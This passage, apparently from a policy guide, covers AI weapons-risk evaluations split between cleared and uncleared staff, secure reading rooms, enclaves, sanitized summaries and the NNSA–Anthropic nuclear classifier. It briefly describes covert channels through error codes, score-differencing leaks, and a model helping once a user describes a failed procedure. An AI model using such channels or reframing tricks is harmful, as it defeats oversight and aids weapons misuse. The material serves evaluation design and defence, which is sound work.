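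The items used for tuning mustn't count towards the final score, since the harness selected the prompt for happening to work on them. If the agency has supplied only 50 questions, this leaves few for scoring.

Developers can help by supplying a model that refuses less. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. With such a model, the operators need fewer prompts written only to get past refusals, and the builders' work on the proxies is more likely to carry over.

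Automatic tuning software can count refusals, but it may not notice that a model has misunderstood what a task requires. For long tasks with tools, at least one cleared person should know how to read a transcript and change the approach. Otherwise, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### How much of the error log comes back

A crash log can reveal the data that caused the crash, so TrojAI returned logs to performers only from its smoke-test server, which held just public data. On the server with the hidden data, NIST suppressed everything a performer's program tried to log. Performers still received their scores, the running time and any errors in launching the program or reading its output. NIST also published a list of possible errors.

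A list like that suits a split pipeline because an official can approve the codes once in advance and then check each report quickly. A builder who reads "Code 14: answer longer than the limit, 12 items" learns what to fix but almost nothing about the questions.

Even codes can leak information. Suppose the harness may return one of 16 codes for each of 200 items. Each code can carry four bits, so a full report can carry 800 bits, or about 100 characters of text. A malicious builder could write the harness to choose codes based on the wording of the questions and smuggle out a sentence. Reporting only how many items received each code makes this much harder.

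Scores also leak information, but more slowly. DIVA's teams received a score for each type of activity, according to the notice *ActEV Sequestered Data Leaderboard, 16 hrs MEVA annotations and WACV workshop*. In a weapons test, scores by topic could reveal what the agency is worried about. Repeated scores also let builders adapt to the hidden items without seeing them. NIST guarded against this with a third set of models that it did not use for feedback. After the first round, several teams still met the target on that third set, and NIST concluded that they had not overfitted to the hidden models.

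### What eight repairs cost

Suppose a developer gives the team 30 days with a new model before release. The harness has eight faults that appear only on the classified network, and each error report needs two working days of review before it can go to the uncleared builders. If the faults appear one after another, the reviews take 16 working days. Starting on a Monday, that is 22 calendar days, which leaves eight for everything else.

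This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the builders repair each fault instantly and that the new code goes in without delay. If inspecting each incoming repair adds one working day, the total becomes 24 working days, or 32 calendar days, and the window closes before the harness works. In TrojAI, performers waited up to ten minutes for the server to detect a new program and up to ten more for the results page to update, a cycle that Reese and colleagues already describe as slow.

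The table shows what different precautions would save, counting only release review and assuming that the reviews follow one another without a gap.

| Arrangement | Reports needing review | Working days | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fault goes out separately | 8 | 16 | 22 |
| Each report covers two faults | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Low-side tests catch five faults beforehand | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| A cleared engineer repairs six faults on the high side | 2 | 4 | 4 |
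| Low-side tests catch five, and the engineer repairs two of the other three | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Putting several faults in one report takes the least effort of these, but it only works if the harness keeps going after an error, since one that stops at the first error reveals only one fault per run. TrojAI's server started the performer's program afresh for each model, so a failure on one model didn't have to stop the rest.

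Having a cleared engineer saves more review time than any other single measure, because she can read the full log and try a repair within minutes. Reese and colleagues note that research code is often written to run with its author watching over it, and she takes the author's place. She should work on the harness before the transfer, or she will spend the first week learning it. However, her repairs create a second version of the code. Unless a description of each repair passes release review and reaches the builders, their next delivery will bring the old fault back. Such engineers are also scarce, and the contractor rule keeps a company from clearing several as a reserve.

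The team can also do much of the debugging before the 30 days begin. Most harness faults don't depend on which model is running, so the operators can rehearse on the high side with the real items and an older model. The eight repairs still take 22 days, but they no longer use up time with the new model.

### How the pipeline fails

If the proxies miss the real difficulty, the pipeline runs smoothly on the low side and then produces new kinds of errors and refusals on the high side. The operators may have to rewrite most of the prompts. TrojAI's performers met a related problem in open research, where a method that detected trojans in image models often failed on language models and took significant work to adapt. A large gap between proxy scores and controlled scores is another warning, although the real items may simply be harder, and only a planned comparison can distinguish the two explanations.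 The builders can't see this gap unless someone releases the scores, so the operators have to watch for it.

Sometimes the builders can't reproduce a fault. The usual sign is that the same error code comes back after they thought they had fixed it. The cause may be trivial. For example, NIST warned DIVA's teams that zip files sometimes lose the setting that allows a script to run, so a system that worked for its builders failed at NIST. NIST told the teams to use another archive format. With two days of review per message, a fault like that could take a week to find.

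If the open proxies also fail on the high side, the operators can run them in a separate session that contains no controlled items and ask to release that log. If the proxies work, something in the real items is causing the fault. An operator can then write a harmless dummy question with the same length and symbols, confirm that it triggers the fault, and submit it for release.

When the operators can't repair a fault themselves, the machine may sit idle while they wait, but that is easy to notice. It is worse if they work around the fault by shortening questions, pasting answers in by hand or skipping whatever crashes. One sign of this is that fewer questions are graded than were loaded. Say the operators load 200 questions, 30 crash, and the model answers 100 of the other 170 correctly. The report might give a score of 59 per cent, but the true score could be between 50 and 65 per cent,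 depending on the missing 30. If the longest questions are the ones that crash, the score may also leave out the most important ones.

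## Setting up a secure reading room

Scores and error codes can't settle every question about an assessment, so a specialist sometimes has to read the transcripts, the threat model or the developer's own test reports. In a secure reading room, approved people can read this material under supervision but can't take copies away.

A government laboratory can set up a secure reading room inside a classified facility so that cleared scientists can read the findings of an assessment they took no part in. These readers already have access, so the room is mainly a way to limit the number of copies and record who read what. A developer can set up a reading room for outside evaluators, who might read internal test results or an account of how the company trained the model. They need the developer's consent, which usually comes with a nondisclosure agreement.

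A reading room can also be remote, with software that displays a document on the reader's own screen and blocks downloading, printing and copying. This saves travel, but it can't stop a reader from photographing the screen or letting someone else see it. A remote room on the ordinary internet is unsuitable for classified documents, and a developer will probably keep its most sensitive files out of it too.

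### Reading is already a release

A secure reading room prevents copying, but export law also covers reading. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* counts a foreign person's visual inspection of an item as a release if it reveals controlled technology or source code.

The company makes a deemed export if it lets the Canadian virologist from the earlier example read an unpublished protocol that needs an export licence for Canada, even if she is supervised, leaves her phone in a locker and takes no notes. Similarly, anyone who reads classified material under supervision still needs a clearance and a need to know.

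A secure reading room helps only with the developer's confidentiality, because a developer can trust more people with its documents if they can't take copies. For all other restrictions, whoever runs the room has to check that each reader is allowed to see each document before confirming a booking. Mistakes are easy to miss because no document goes missing, so someone has to compare the visitor register with the list of controlled documents to find them.

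### Lessons from the trade-deal reading rooms

The talks on TTIP, a trade deal that the EU and the US negotiated but never concluded, left a good record of how such rooms work. The European Parliament had one for its members. In December 2015 the two sides agreed that members of national parliaments could also read the texts, in rooms that each country set up in a ministry under common rules, according to EPRS's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016). (EPRS is the Parliament's research service.)

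The European Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015) describes how a visit worked. A reader had to be on the access list and complete a security briefing once. She then emailed to book a slot of up to two hours. On arrival she signed a declaration and put her phone and other devices in a locker. A staff member recorded her arrival time and stayed with her throughout. She could take handwritten notes on watermarked paper and keep them. Before she left, the staff member checked that the documents were complete and recorded the time.

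A developer could adopt most of this unchanged, but users complained about some parts that would hurt an assessment, most obviously the limited time. In Berlin, the German MP Kipping counted about 300 pages to read in two hours, or 24 seconds a page, as she describes in *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room*. The room opened only twice a day, for two hours each time, according to Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016). Kipping opposed the deal and wanted the text made public, so she had reason to complain, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

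Evaluators may face far more reading than she did. If an assessment produces 2,000 transcripts and each takes five minutes to read, one person needs about 167 hours, or 84 two-hour visits. A random sample of 100 would still take a little over eight hours, or five visits. It makes more sense to let evaluators book whole days, with the number of days based on the amount of material.

Search tools save even more time. The Berlin room had eight computers and some dictionaries but no internet connection. An evaluator needs full-text search, a way to draw random samples and software for counting and plotting, all of which can run offline. Without them she will tend to read whichever documents the developer put first.

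Kipping also objected that she couldn't bring a specialist, even one with a security clearance, although she needed trade lawyers to explain the wording. The European Parliament normally admitted one reader at a time to a room with two seats. US senators had to read a Pacific trade deal without their assistants, according to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*. In a weapons assessment, the virologist and the engineer should instead read together if both are eligible, because the virologist can tell whether a protocol would work and the engineer can tell whether the prompt tested the model fairly. If the supervisor works for the developer, he should be able to see them but not hear them.

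### Notes, logs and appeals

Rules on note-taking varied. The senators could not take notes. EPRS says readers in the TTIP rooms could use a pencil, but The Journal reported that Luke Ming Flanagan, an Irish member of the European Parliament, was not allowed to make notes in a Brussels room. In Dublin, members of parliament could not transcribe the text.

A ban on transcription would be especially harmful in an assessment, because the exact wording of a model's answer is often the evidence. Graders could grade "heat the mixture" differently from "heating might help." Readers should be able to mark the passages they need and submit them for release review along with their notes.

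The European Parliament let readers leave with their notes, and its rules mention no check of them. That is too loose for most assessment material. In a classified facility, notes on classified findings need review before release. In a developer's room, the reviewer usually works for the company that the notes may criticise, so the agreement should list in advance what the reviewer may delete, such as details of the model's architecture or safety filters. It should also set a deadline for the review and require a reason for each deletion.

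Kipping also found a gap in the secrecy rules. She could not report what she had read, but she could write that nothing in the text supported the economy minister's claim that small firms would benefit. An evaluator might similarly want to say that she saw no test of the model on toxins. That may be her most useful finding, so the agreement should settle beforehand whether she can publish it.

She also noticed misspellings, such as "andd" and "teh", and suspected, but couldn't confirm, that officials had planted them to trace leaks. A developer shouldn't plant errors in technical documents, where a changed digit could alter a finding. A watermark with the reader's name is safer.

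A log of visits, opened files and searches helps trace a leak, but search terms also reveal what an evaluator suspects. A developer that reads them could prepare its defence or train the next model on the same topics. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access often overlook the evaluators' own privacy, and that without it people can't fully trust the results. A neutral party could hold the search log and open it only after a suspected leak.

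The European Parliament's procedure includes instructions for staff on where to report an incident, but no way for readers to contest a restriction. An agreement with a developer can name an outside person to settle disputes over notes within a few days. No outsider can overrule an agency on classified material, although Executive Order 13526 lets people with authorised access challenge a classification they think is wrong.

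The log can also show that a room isn't working. If every reader opens the summary and nobody reaches the transcripts, either the visits are too short or the search tools are too poor. If the reviewer deletes large parts of most notes, either the reviewer is too strict or the readers didn't understand the rules.

### What RUSI found about outside access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the wider problem of letting outsiders into a developer's systems. It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society. Most of the work took place in three online workshops between October and December 2025, and participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Google supported the project. The study covers closed models and private or independent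 evaluators, but not regulators.

Its main product is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it contributes little or only indirectly. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a reading room and includes prompting for comparison.

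| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |

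The risk of accidental exposure is rated high for all three kinds of material that a developer might put in a reading room, and a room that allows no copying addresses that risk. It does much less to stop someone from rebuilding capabilities, because a skilled reader can remember a training method.

The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of their real-world examples have nothing to do with outside evaluation. One comes close: Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A reading room that nothing could leave would have prevented that leak, but it would also have ruled out much of the research.

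Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as screening evaluators, reviewing session logs, ending logins automatically and destroying data afterwards. They assign every control to the developer, either alone or jointly with the evaluator. They argue that evaluators should request only the access they need and that developers should make it technically hard to extract more. They also want the industry to agree on terms for levels of access and on practices for granting and revoking it, and they ask for data from real evaluations and incidents to correct the matrix.

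### Running approved code instead of reading

Secure computation lets an evaluator get answers from confidential material without reading it. She writes a program that queries the material, the owner approves the program, and she receives only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes this workflow for PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In one trial, four outside researchers queried data from the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion without receiving the data, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*.

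That arrangement protects the owner of the data. To protect the evaluator's questions as well, the two sides need a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware. Data enter it encrypted, and even the owner of the machine can't look inside while the program runs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

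Each side first provided a mock version of its asset, with invented content in the same format. A researcher wrote her program using the mocks and submitted it with rules on what could go in and come out. Both sides reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's data. The hardware also produced a signed record of the software installed in the enclave, which both sides could check. The encrypted model and questions were then loaded into the enclave, the program ran, and the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down, which erased its remaining data.

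Writing, approving and running the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly 27 minutes coming to an agreement.

This rehearsal used harmless material, with GPT-2, which has been public for years, as the model and five rows of a biology dataset as the test set. It therefore provides some evidence about the paperwork but little about how well the method would protect a valuable model. Trask and colleagues also report that the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. They warn that on larger groups of chips, the timing of messages between chips could leak more information.

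The US centre joined this work in 2026. On March 27, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on testing AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, with national security as one possible reason. The announcement reports no trial, and the uses it mentions are ordinary, such as measuring how much AI improves productivity.

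In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with confidential questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which tried to elicit harmful content in a Singaporean context (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

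The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can do this with assets they really want to protect. But all these accounts come from participants, and Flash-Lite is a small model that the public could already use, so Google risked less than it would with an unreleased one. The prompts were private but not classified, and classified material needs much stricter protection. Isaac and colleagues also note that contracts and no-logging rules had long kept outside prompts confidential; the enclave adds proof that the company followed them.

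### What the answers can still disclose

An enclave protects its inputs, but the approved program determines what information leaves the enclave. If the program returns full transcripts, whoever receives them can read everything the model wrote, including any controlled technology.

Combined scores can also reveal results on individual items. Suppose an evaluator asks how many of 100 confidential items the model answered correctly and gets 62. She then asks about the first 99 and gets 61, so she knows that the model answered item 100 correctly, which she couldn't have learned from either score alone. With enough such pairs, she could recover the result for every item.

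The owner can prevent this by reviewing her requests together, refusing questions about nearly identical groups, or adding a little random noise to each count. If the two answers might each be off by three, their difference reveals almost nothing about item 100. Differential privacy, the formal version of adding noise, sets the noise so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the likely answer.

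An evaluator may also want to look inside the model for hidden abilities. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that returns selected measurements of the model's internal workings but not its weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone can extract.

Restricting an evaluation's outputs makes it less informative, because a score alone doesn't explain why the model failed. For a weapons test, an eligible person will therefore usually have to read at least a sample of the transcripts, and the team will still need a secure room for that.

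### Whether encryption satisfies export law

Both sets of US export rules make some allowance for encryption. Under the EAR, sending, taking or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the technology is encrypted end to end to a set standard, according to BIS. The ITAR have a parallel provision, as the eCFR shows. That provision doesn't apply if someone intentionally sends the data to a person in Russia or certain other countries, or stores it there, according to JD Supra. If the conditions are met, a team can keep encrypted test items on a server in London without exporting them.

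The allowance for encrypted data ends when a foreign person can read the content. BIS's rule on releases requires the same authorisation for using a password or key to release technology as for exporting it directly. The allowance therefore does little for a remote reading room, whose purpose is to show readers the plain text, and it does not cover classified material at all.

It is less clear how the provisions apply to an enclave, because they refer to sending, taking and storing data, while an enclave has to decrypt data to compute with it. A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping the enclave and the files in the United States, because moving technology within the country isn't an export unless a foreign person gains access to it.

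A foreign evaluator can probably receive a score alone from the program without a licence, but the program should send any transcript that may contain controlled technology only to a colleague who is eligible to read it.

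## Writing summaries that uncleared colleagues can act on

Most members of a split team never see the controlled transcripts, so they rely on what an eligible colleague writes after reading them. If she writes only that the model "showed some concerning capabilities", she reveals nothing sensitive, but her colleagues can't act on it. The engineer who maintains the model's safety filters, for example, needs to know what kind of conversation to look for. A good sanitized summary describes that kind of conversation but leaves out anything that would help someone build a weapon.

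US intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they warn a local police force about a threat they learned of in secret. They use a tearline, a portion of a classified report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The Federation of American Scientists' public list of these directives still shows the 2012 version.

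The directive doesn't bind AI companies or universities, but they could copy most of it. A tearline may still be classified. The directive calls for a lower classification only "when possible", so a team with uncleared members should ask for an unclassified text from the start.

Weapons assessments also differ from ordinary intelligence in what has to stay secret. An agency that learns of a planned attack mostly wants to hide how it found out, and it can pass on the warning. In a weapons assessment, the finding may be the most dangerous part, because a correct answer from the model also serves as instructions. The writer therefore often has to remove some of the substance as well as the source. If a detail of a weapon design is still classified as Restricted Data, the summary has to leave it out, however carefully the writer could word it.

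### Starting from the reader's decision

ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) sets out five principles for intelligence reports and ranks "Know Your Customers" first. Under that principle, analysts should work out before publication who will read a report, what those readers need and what classification level they can receive. An evaluation team can do this before testing begins by asking each uncleared colleague what they will have to decide.

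| Reader | Decision | What the summary must contain | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter engineer | Which conversations to block or flag | The form the harmful conversations took, and harmless ones that look similar | The procedure the model helped with |
| Author of proxy tasks | Whether to change the open tasks | How the real tasks differ in length, difficulty and tools | The controlled questions |
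| Release manager | Whether to delay the model | How much the model helped, whom it would help, and how sure the reviewers are | Individual answers |

One summary for all three readers would either give each of them more than they need or be too vague for the engineer. Separate short summaries are safer, but the reviewer who approves them should read them together, since one person may end up with all of them.

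Suppose cleared reviewers hold 12 long conversations with a model about one laboratory procedure. They chose the procedure because an intelligence report described a real group that had failed at it. The model refuses when they ask for the procedure directly. But when they describe a failed attempt and ask what went wrong, the model gives advice that would work, and it does so in nine of the 12 conversations.

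The writer first separates the finding from its source and method. The finding is that the model helps people fix a failed procedure. The source is the intelligence report, which explains why the reviewers picked this procedure, and the method includes their exact prompts. She might then write:

> We tested the March version of the model with its safeguards on. In 9 of 12 long conversations, it gave workable advice on fixing a failed laboratory procedure. It refused direct requests but helped when the user described the failure first. Two specialists graded the answers. We are confident that the model behaves this way, but less sure that its advice would help someone without laboratory training.

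The engineer can now test his filters on conversations that open with a failed experiment, without knowing which procedure the reviewers used or why it interested them.

The writer can start with a very general statement and add only enough detail for the reader to do his job. An engineer told only that "there is a problem in biology" would block students' coursework, and if told that "there is a problem with laboratory troubleshooting", he would block working scientists. Once he also knows about the refused request and the described failure, he can build a fairly narrow filter. Knowing the name of the procedure would let him narrow it further, but probably not by enough to justify the disclosure.

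She can't test a draft on the engineer, because he isn't allowed to see it until an official has approved it. But she can show it to a cleared colleague who hasn't read the full findings and ask what he would do next. If his answer isn't what she intended, the draft needs more work.

Sometimes open evidence makes the controlled detail unnecessary. ODNI's 2017 directive advises analysts to use the report with the lowest classification when reports at several levels contain similar information of similar credibility. If a proxy task produces the same behaviour as the controlled one, the writer can give the engineer the proxy transcript, subject to the usual export check, and say little or nothing about the controlled conversation.

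### Stating confidence

Rewriting can change how certain a finding sounds. A cleared report might contain "we assess with low confidence that the model could help a trained chemist, based on one conversation". After two rounds of cuts, this could become "the model can help chemists". The shorter version contains less sensitive detail but is a much stronger claim.

The 2017 directive forbids this. A sanitized version must match the original in its facts, judgements, confidence levels and words of probability. Only a cleared person can check the match. She can compare just the verbs and qualifiers in the two texts side by side, which takes a few minutes.

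Readers also need to know roughly what a judgement rests on. According to ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, intelligence reports should include enough about their sources for readers to assess their quality and scope. The equivalent in an AI assessment is the number of test items, who graded them, whether the model's safeguards were on and whether the testers had time to improve their prompts. Little of this is likely to be sensitive. If the exact number of items is sensitive, the summary can still give a rough one, such as "a few" or "several dozen".

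The tearline directive requires an agency that passes on an unevaluated domestic threat report to label the source's credibility. The agency writes "potentially credible" if it has a basis for thinking so and "undetermined" if it has too little information to judge. A team could label a surprising transcript in the same way while specialists check whether the advice would work. The engineer could then prepare a filter without treating the result as settled.

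Some words also mean different things to cleared and uncleared staff. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that safeguards in nuclear policy are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. At an AI company, safeguards are the filters and monitoring around a model. An engineer who reads that a scenario "assumes weak safeguards" could easily think of the wrong kind, so the writer should define the term or avoid it.

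### Getting a summary released

Under the tearline directive, agencies generally issue threat reports with a tearline attached. The author writes the releasable text while the evidence is fresh, and readers don't have to ask for it. Readers can still request a tearline for a report that has none, or for a point the existing one omits, but they have to explain who will read it and why.

The agency generally has to answer a routine request within seven calendar days and an urgent one within 24 hours. A request is urgent only if it involves an imminent or immediate threat to the United States or its people. If a developer gives the evaluators only 30 days with a model and each routine answer takes the full seven days, a team that waits for each answer before sending the next request can make only four. It would do better to agree on a template with the release official before testing starts,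 so that the official has to check only what the writer filled in.

The person who makes the request may also propose wording. The agency must explore ways to accommodate it, although only the agency can approve it. In a split team, the filter engineer could submit an unfinished sentence such as "The model is more likely to help when the user ___", and the cleared writer could complete it. This would save both of them some guessing, since the engineer knows what would be useful to him and the writer knows what is sensitive.

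The directive lists what a tearline may omit, including details that identify a source, counterintelligence information, material that a foreign government shared under restrictions, and anything that a court has barred from release. A team could write a similar list for its own assessments and require release officials to name the category that each deleted sentence falls under. The team would then notice if an official often deleted things merely because they were embarrassing.

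An agency that refuses a request must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. If the agencies still disagree, the matter can go to the Director of National Intelligence. When several agencies have a stake in sensitive terrorism information, the National Counterterrorism Center can call a meeting to agree on the wording. The same arrangement would suit an assessment that combines material from the Energy Department and an intelligence agency, since separate reviews could each remove a different part of the same sentence.

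ODNI's directive on markings, *ICD 710*, tells authors to decide whether to classify information separately from whether its distribution needs limits, and to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive limits. A foreign colleague's copy still needs the usual export check.

### Questions, corrections and signs of failure

Even the best summary will leave the engineer with questions. Each intelligence agency must name at least one contact for tearline requests, and a split team should do the same. The contact should record each approved answer and send it to everyone who received the summary, so that readers don't have different versions.

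Refusals can leak information too. If the engineer asks whether the procedure involved a virus, a bacterium or a toxin, and the contact says "no" twice and "I can't say" once, he can infer which one it was. So she has to refuse every question of that type, including those she could safely answer "no."

A summary can also go out of date. Agencies must tell readers of a tearline when their assessment of the source's credibility changes. Similarly, if a specialist finds that two of the nine successful answers in the earlier example would have failed, everyone who has the summary needs the correction. Tearlines for national terrorism alerts must state, where possible, how long the information will remain applicable. For an AI model, giving the version and the test date serves much the same purpose.

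The usual sign that a summary is too vague is that the engineer who reads it changes no filters. He may instead change far too much, and legitimate users start complaining about refusals. If two engineers build different filters from the same summary, the writer probably left out the feature that distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones. Too much detail is harder to notice, because readers rarely complain about it. A cleared reviewer can look for it by reading what the engineers write afterwards, such as filter rules and code comments, and checking whether anyone has worked out the withheld information.

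### The NNSA's list for Anthropic

The best-documented case of a usable summary in AI testing comes from the NNSA's work with Anthropic. Their formal partnership began in February 2024. Axios reported that the top secret tests started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic described the partnership's results in August 2025.

By then, NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, features that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA withheld the underlying findings but prepared the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's team.

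Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Testing it was awkward because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other its best evidence.

Anthropic and the NNSA solved this by using synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of harmful and benign test cases. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments and repeated the process. Anthropic says that overcoming the differences between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

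The list worked as a summary because Anthropic had to decide which conversations to flag, and descriptions of the conversations were enough for that. The company didn't need to know whether any of Claude's answers had alarmed the NNSA's specialists, or which ones.

### What the test figures show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts.

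Anthropic didn't publish how many prompts were harmful, but the percentages allow an estimate. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. The misses made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73 per cent of the set was harmful. With 300 prompts, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
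|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

These counts are inferred, and because of rounding, no set of exactly 300 prompts reproduces all the published percentages. The smallest larger set that reproduces them has between 312 and 319 prompts, with 12 misses and between 79 and 90 benign prompts.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A classifier with that rate would have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 81 benign prompts without a mistake. With between 79 and 90 benign prompts, the limit is between 3.3 and 3.8 per cent. The classifier also missed 12 of about 230 harmful prompts, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 3 to 9 per cent.

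Suppose Claude has 10,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics and ten harmful ones. With a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, the classifier would flag 370 innocent conversations along with nine or ten of the harmful ones. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag only ten innocent ones. The synthetic test is consistent with both rates, so its roughly 80 benign prompts are too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate education, medicine or research.

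The 96 per cent accuracy figure is even less useful, because it depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly three quarters of the test set was harmful, whereas the harmful share of real conversations is presumably tiny. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error the classifier made. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that the classifier had labelled harmless conversations as harmful, then corrected this to say that it had labelled 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations as benign. A summary for an engineer should give both error rates and the number of prompts behind each.

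Another reason to expect worse results outside the test is that the NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier, through the indicators, and the test prompts, through the examples. Neither would cover a kind of harmful conversation that the NNSA hadn't thought of. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and it isn't clear from its account whether the published figures come from prompts kept out of those rounds.

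### False alarms in real traffic

Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic when it published these figures. Real conversations were more varied than the synthetic ones, which were clearly harmful or clearly benign. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

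Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization. The tool reviews several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it identified the exchanges as harmless discussions of current events. The false alarms required some extra processing, but Anthropic doesn't mention any harm to the users.

The classifier also flagged deliberately harmful prompts from members of Anthropic's red team, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers weren't writing for this classifier. But they were still professionals posing as attackers, and Anthropic didn't report how many of their prompts the classifier missed. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate for real traffic, so outsiders can't tell whether there were a handful of Middle East cases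 or thousands.

### Secrets the model never saw

A sceptic could object that the NNSA was testing for something very unlikely to happen. If Anthropic never trained Claude on classified weapon designs, the model may have no secrets to reveal, and a test in which it reveals none would not be evidence that its safeguards work.

People have derived classified information from public sources before. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A model trained on far more text than Phillips had read could conceivably derive classified information in the same way.

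This shows that the test was worth running, but it doesn't show that Claude can design a weapon. Even with a design, building a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium. The sceptic's point limits what anyone should infer from a clean result, which could reflect the model's ignorance, good safeguards or weak prompting by the testers. A cleared writer who reports a clean result should say which of these explanations the testers could rule out.

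The objection is weaker against the classifier, which looks for conversations that resemble an attempt to develop a weapon. Such an attempt is worth noticing even if the model's answers are useless.

The complaint that Anthropic has to take the NNSA's list on trust is harder to answer. Anthropic can tell when an indicator produces false alarms, as it did with the news from the Middle East, but not when an indicator is missing, because it doesn't know what the conversations it misses would look like. If the NNSA misjudged how a real proliferator would talk to a chatbot, the classifier would miss him and nobody at Anthropic would find out.

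The NNSA could reduce this risk without disclosing more. Specialists who did not help write the list could produce new harmful prompts inside the secure environment, run them through a copy of the classifier there, and send Anthropic only the share of prompts it caught. A big drop from 94.8 per cent would show that the list has gaps, though the company would need another summary to fix them.

### What the laboratories disclose

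Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for them, according to the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February 2026. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", which inform the safety measures the two develop together.

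This looks like a reasonable division. A release manager can use a metric, and an engineer can use guidance like that in the indicator list. But the system card doesn't include the metrics or an example of the guidance, so outsiders can't judge whether together they would be enough to make a decision about a new model.

Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would use OpenAI's models in their own work, including a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on safety. The arrangement places cleared people inside the developer, although it doesn't test whether the models could help someone build a weapon.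 A company with such staff could have them read an agency's findings, if they also had a need to know, and draft the summary for their uncleared colleagues.

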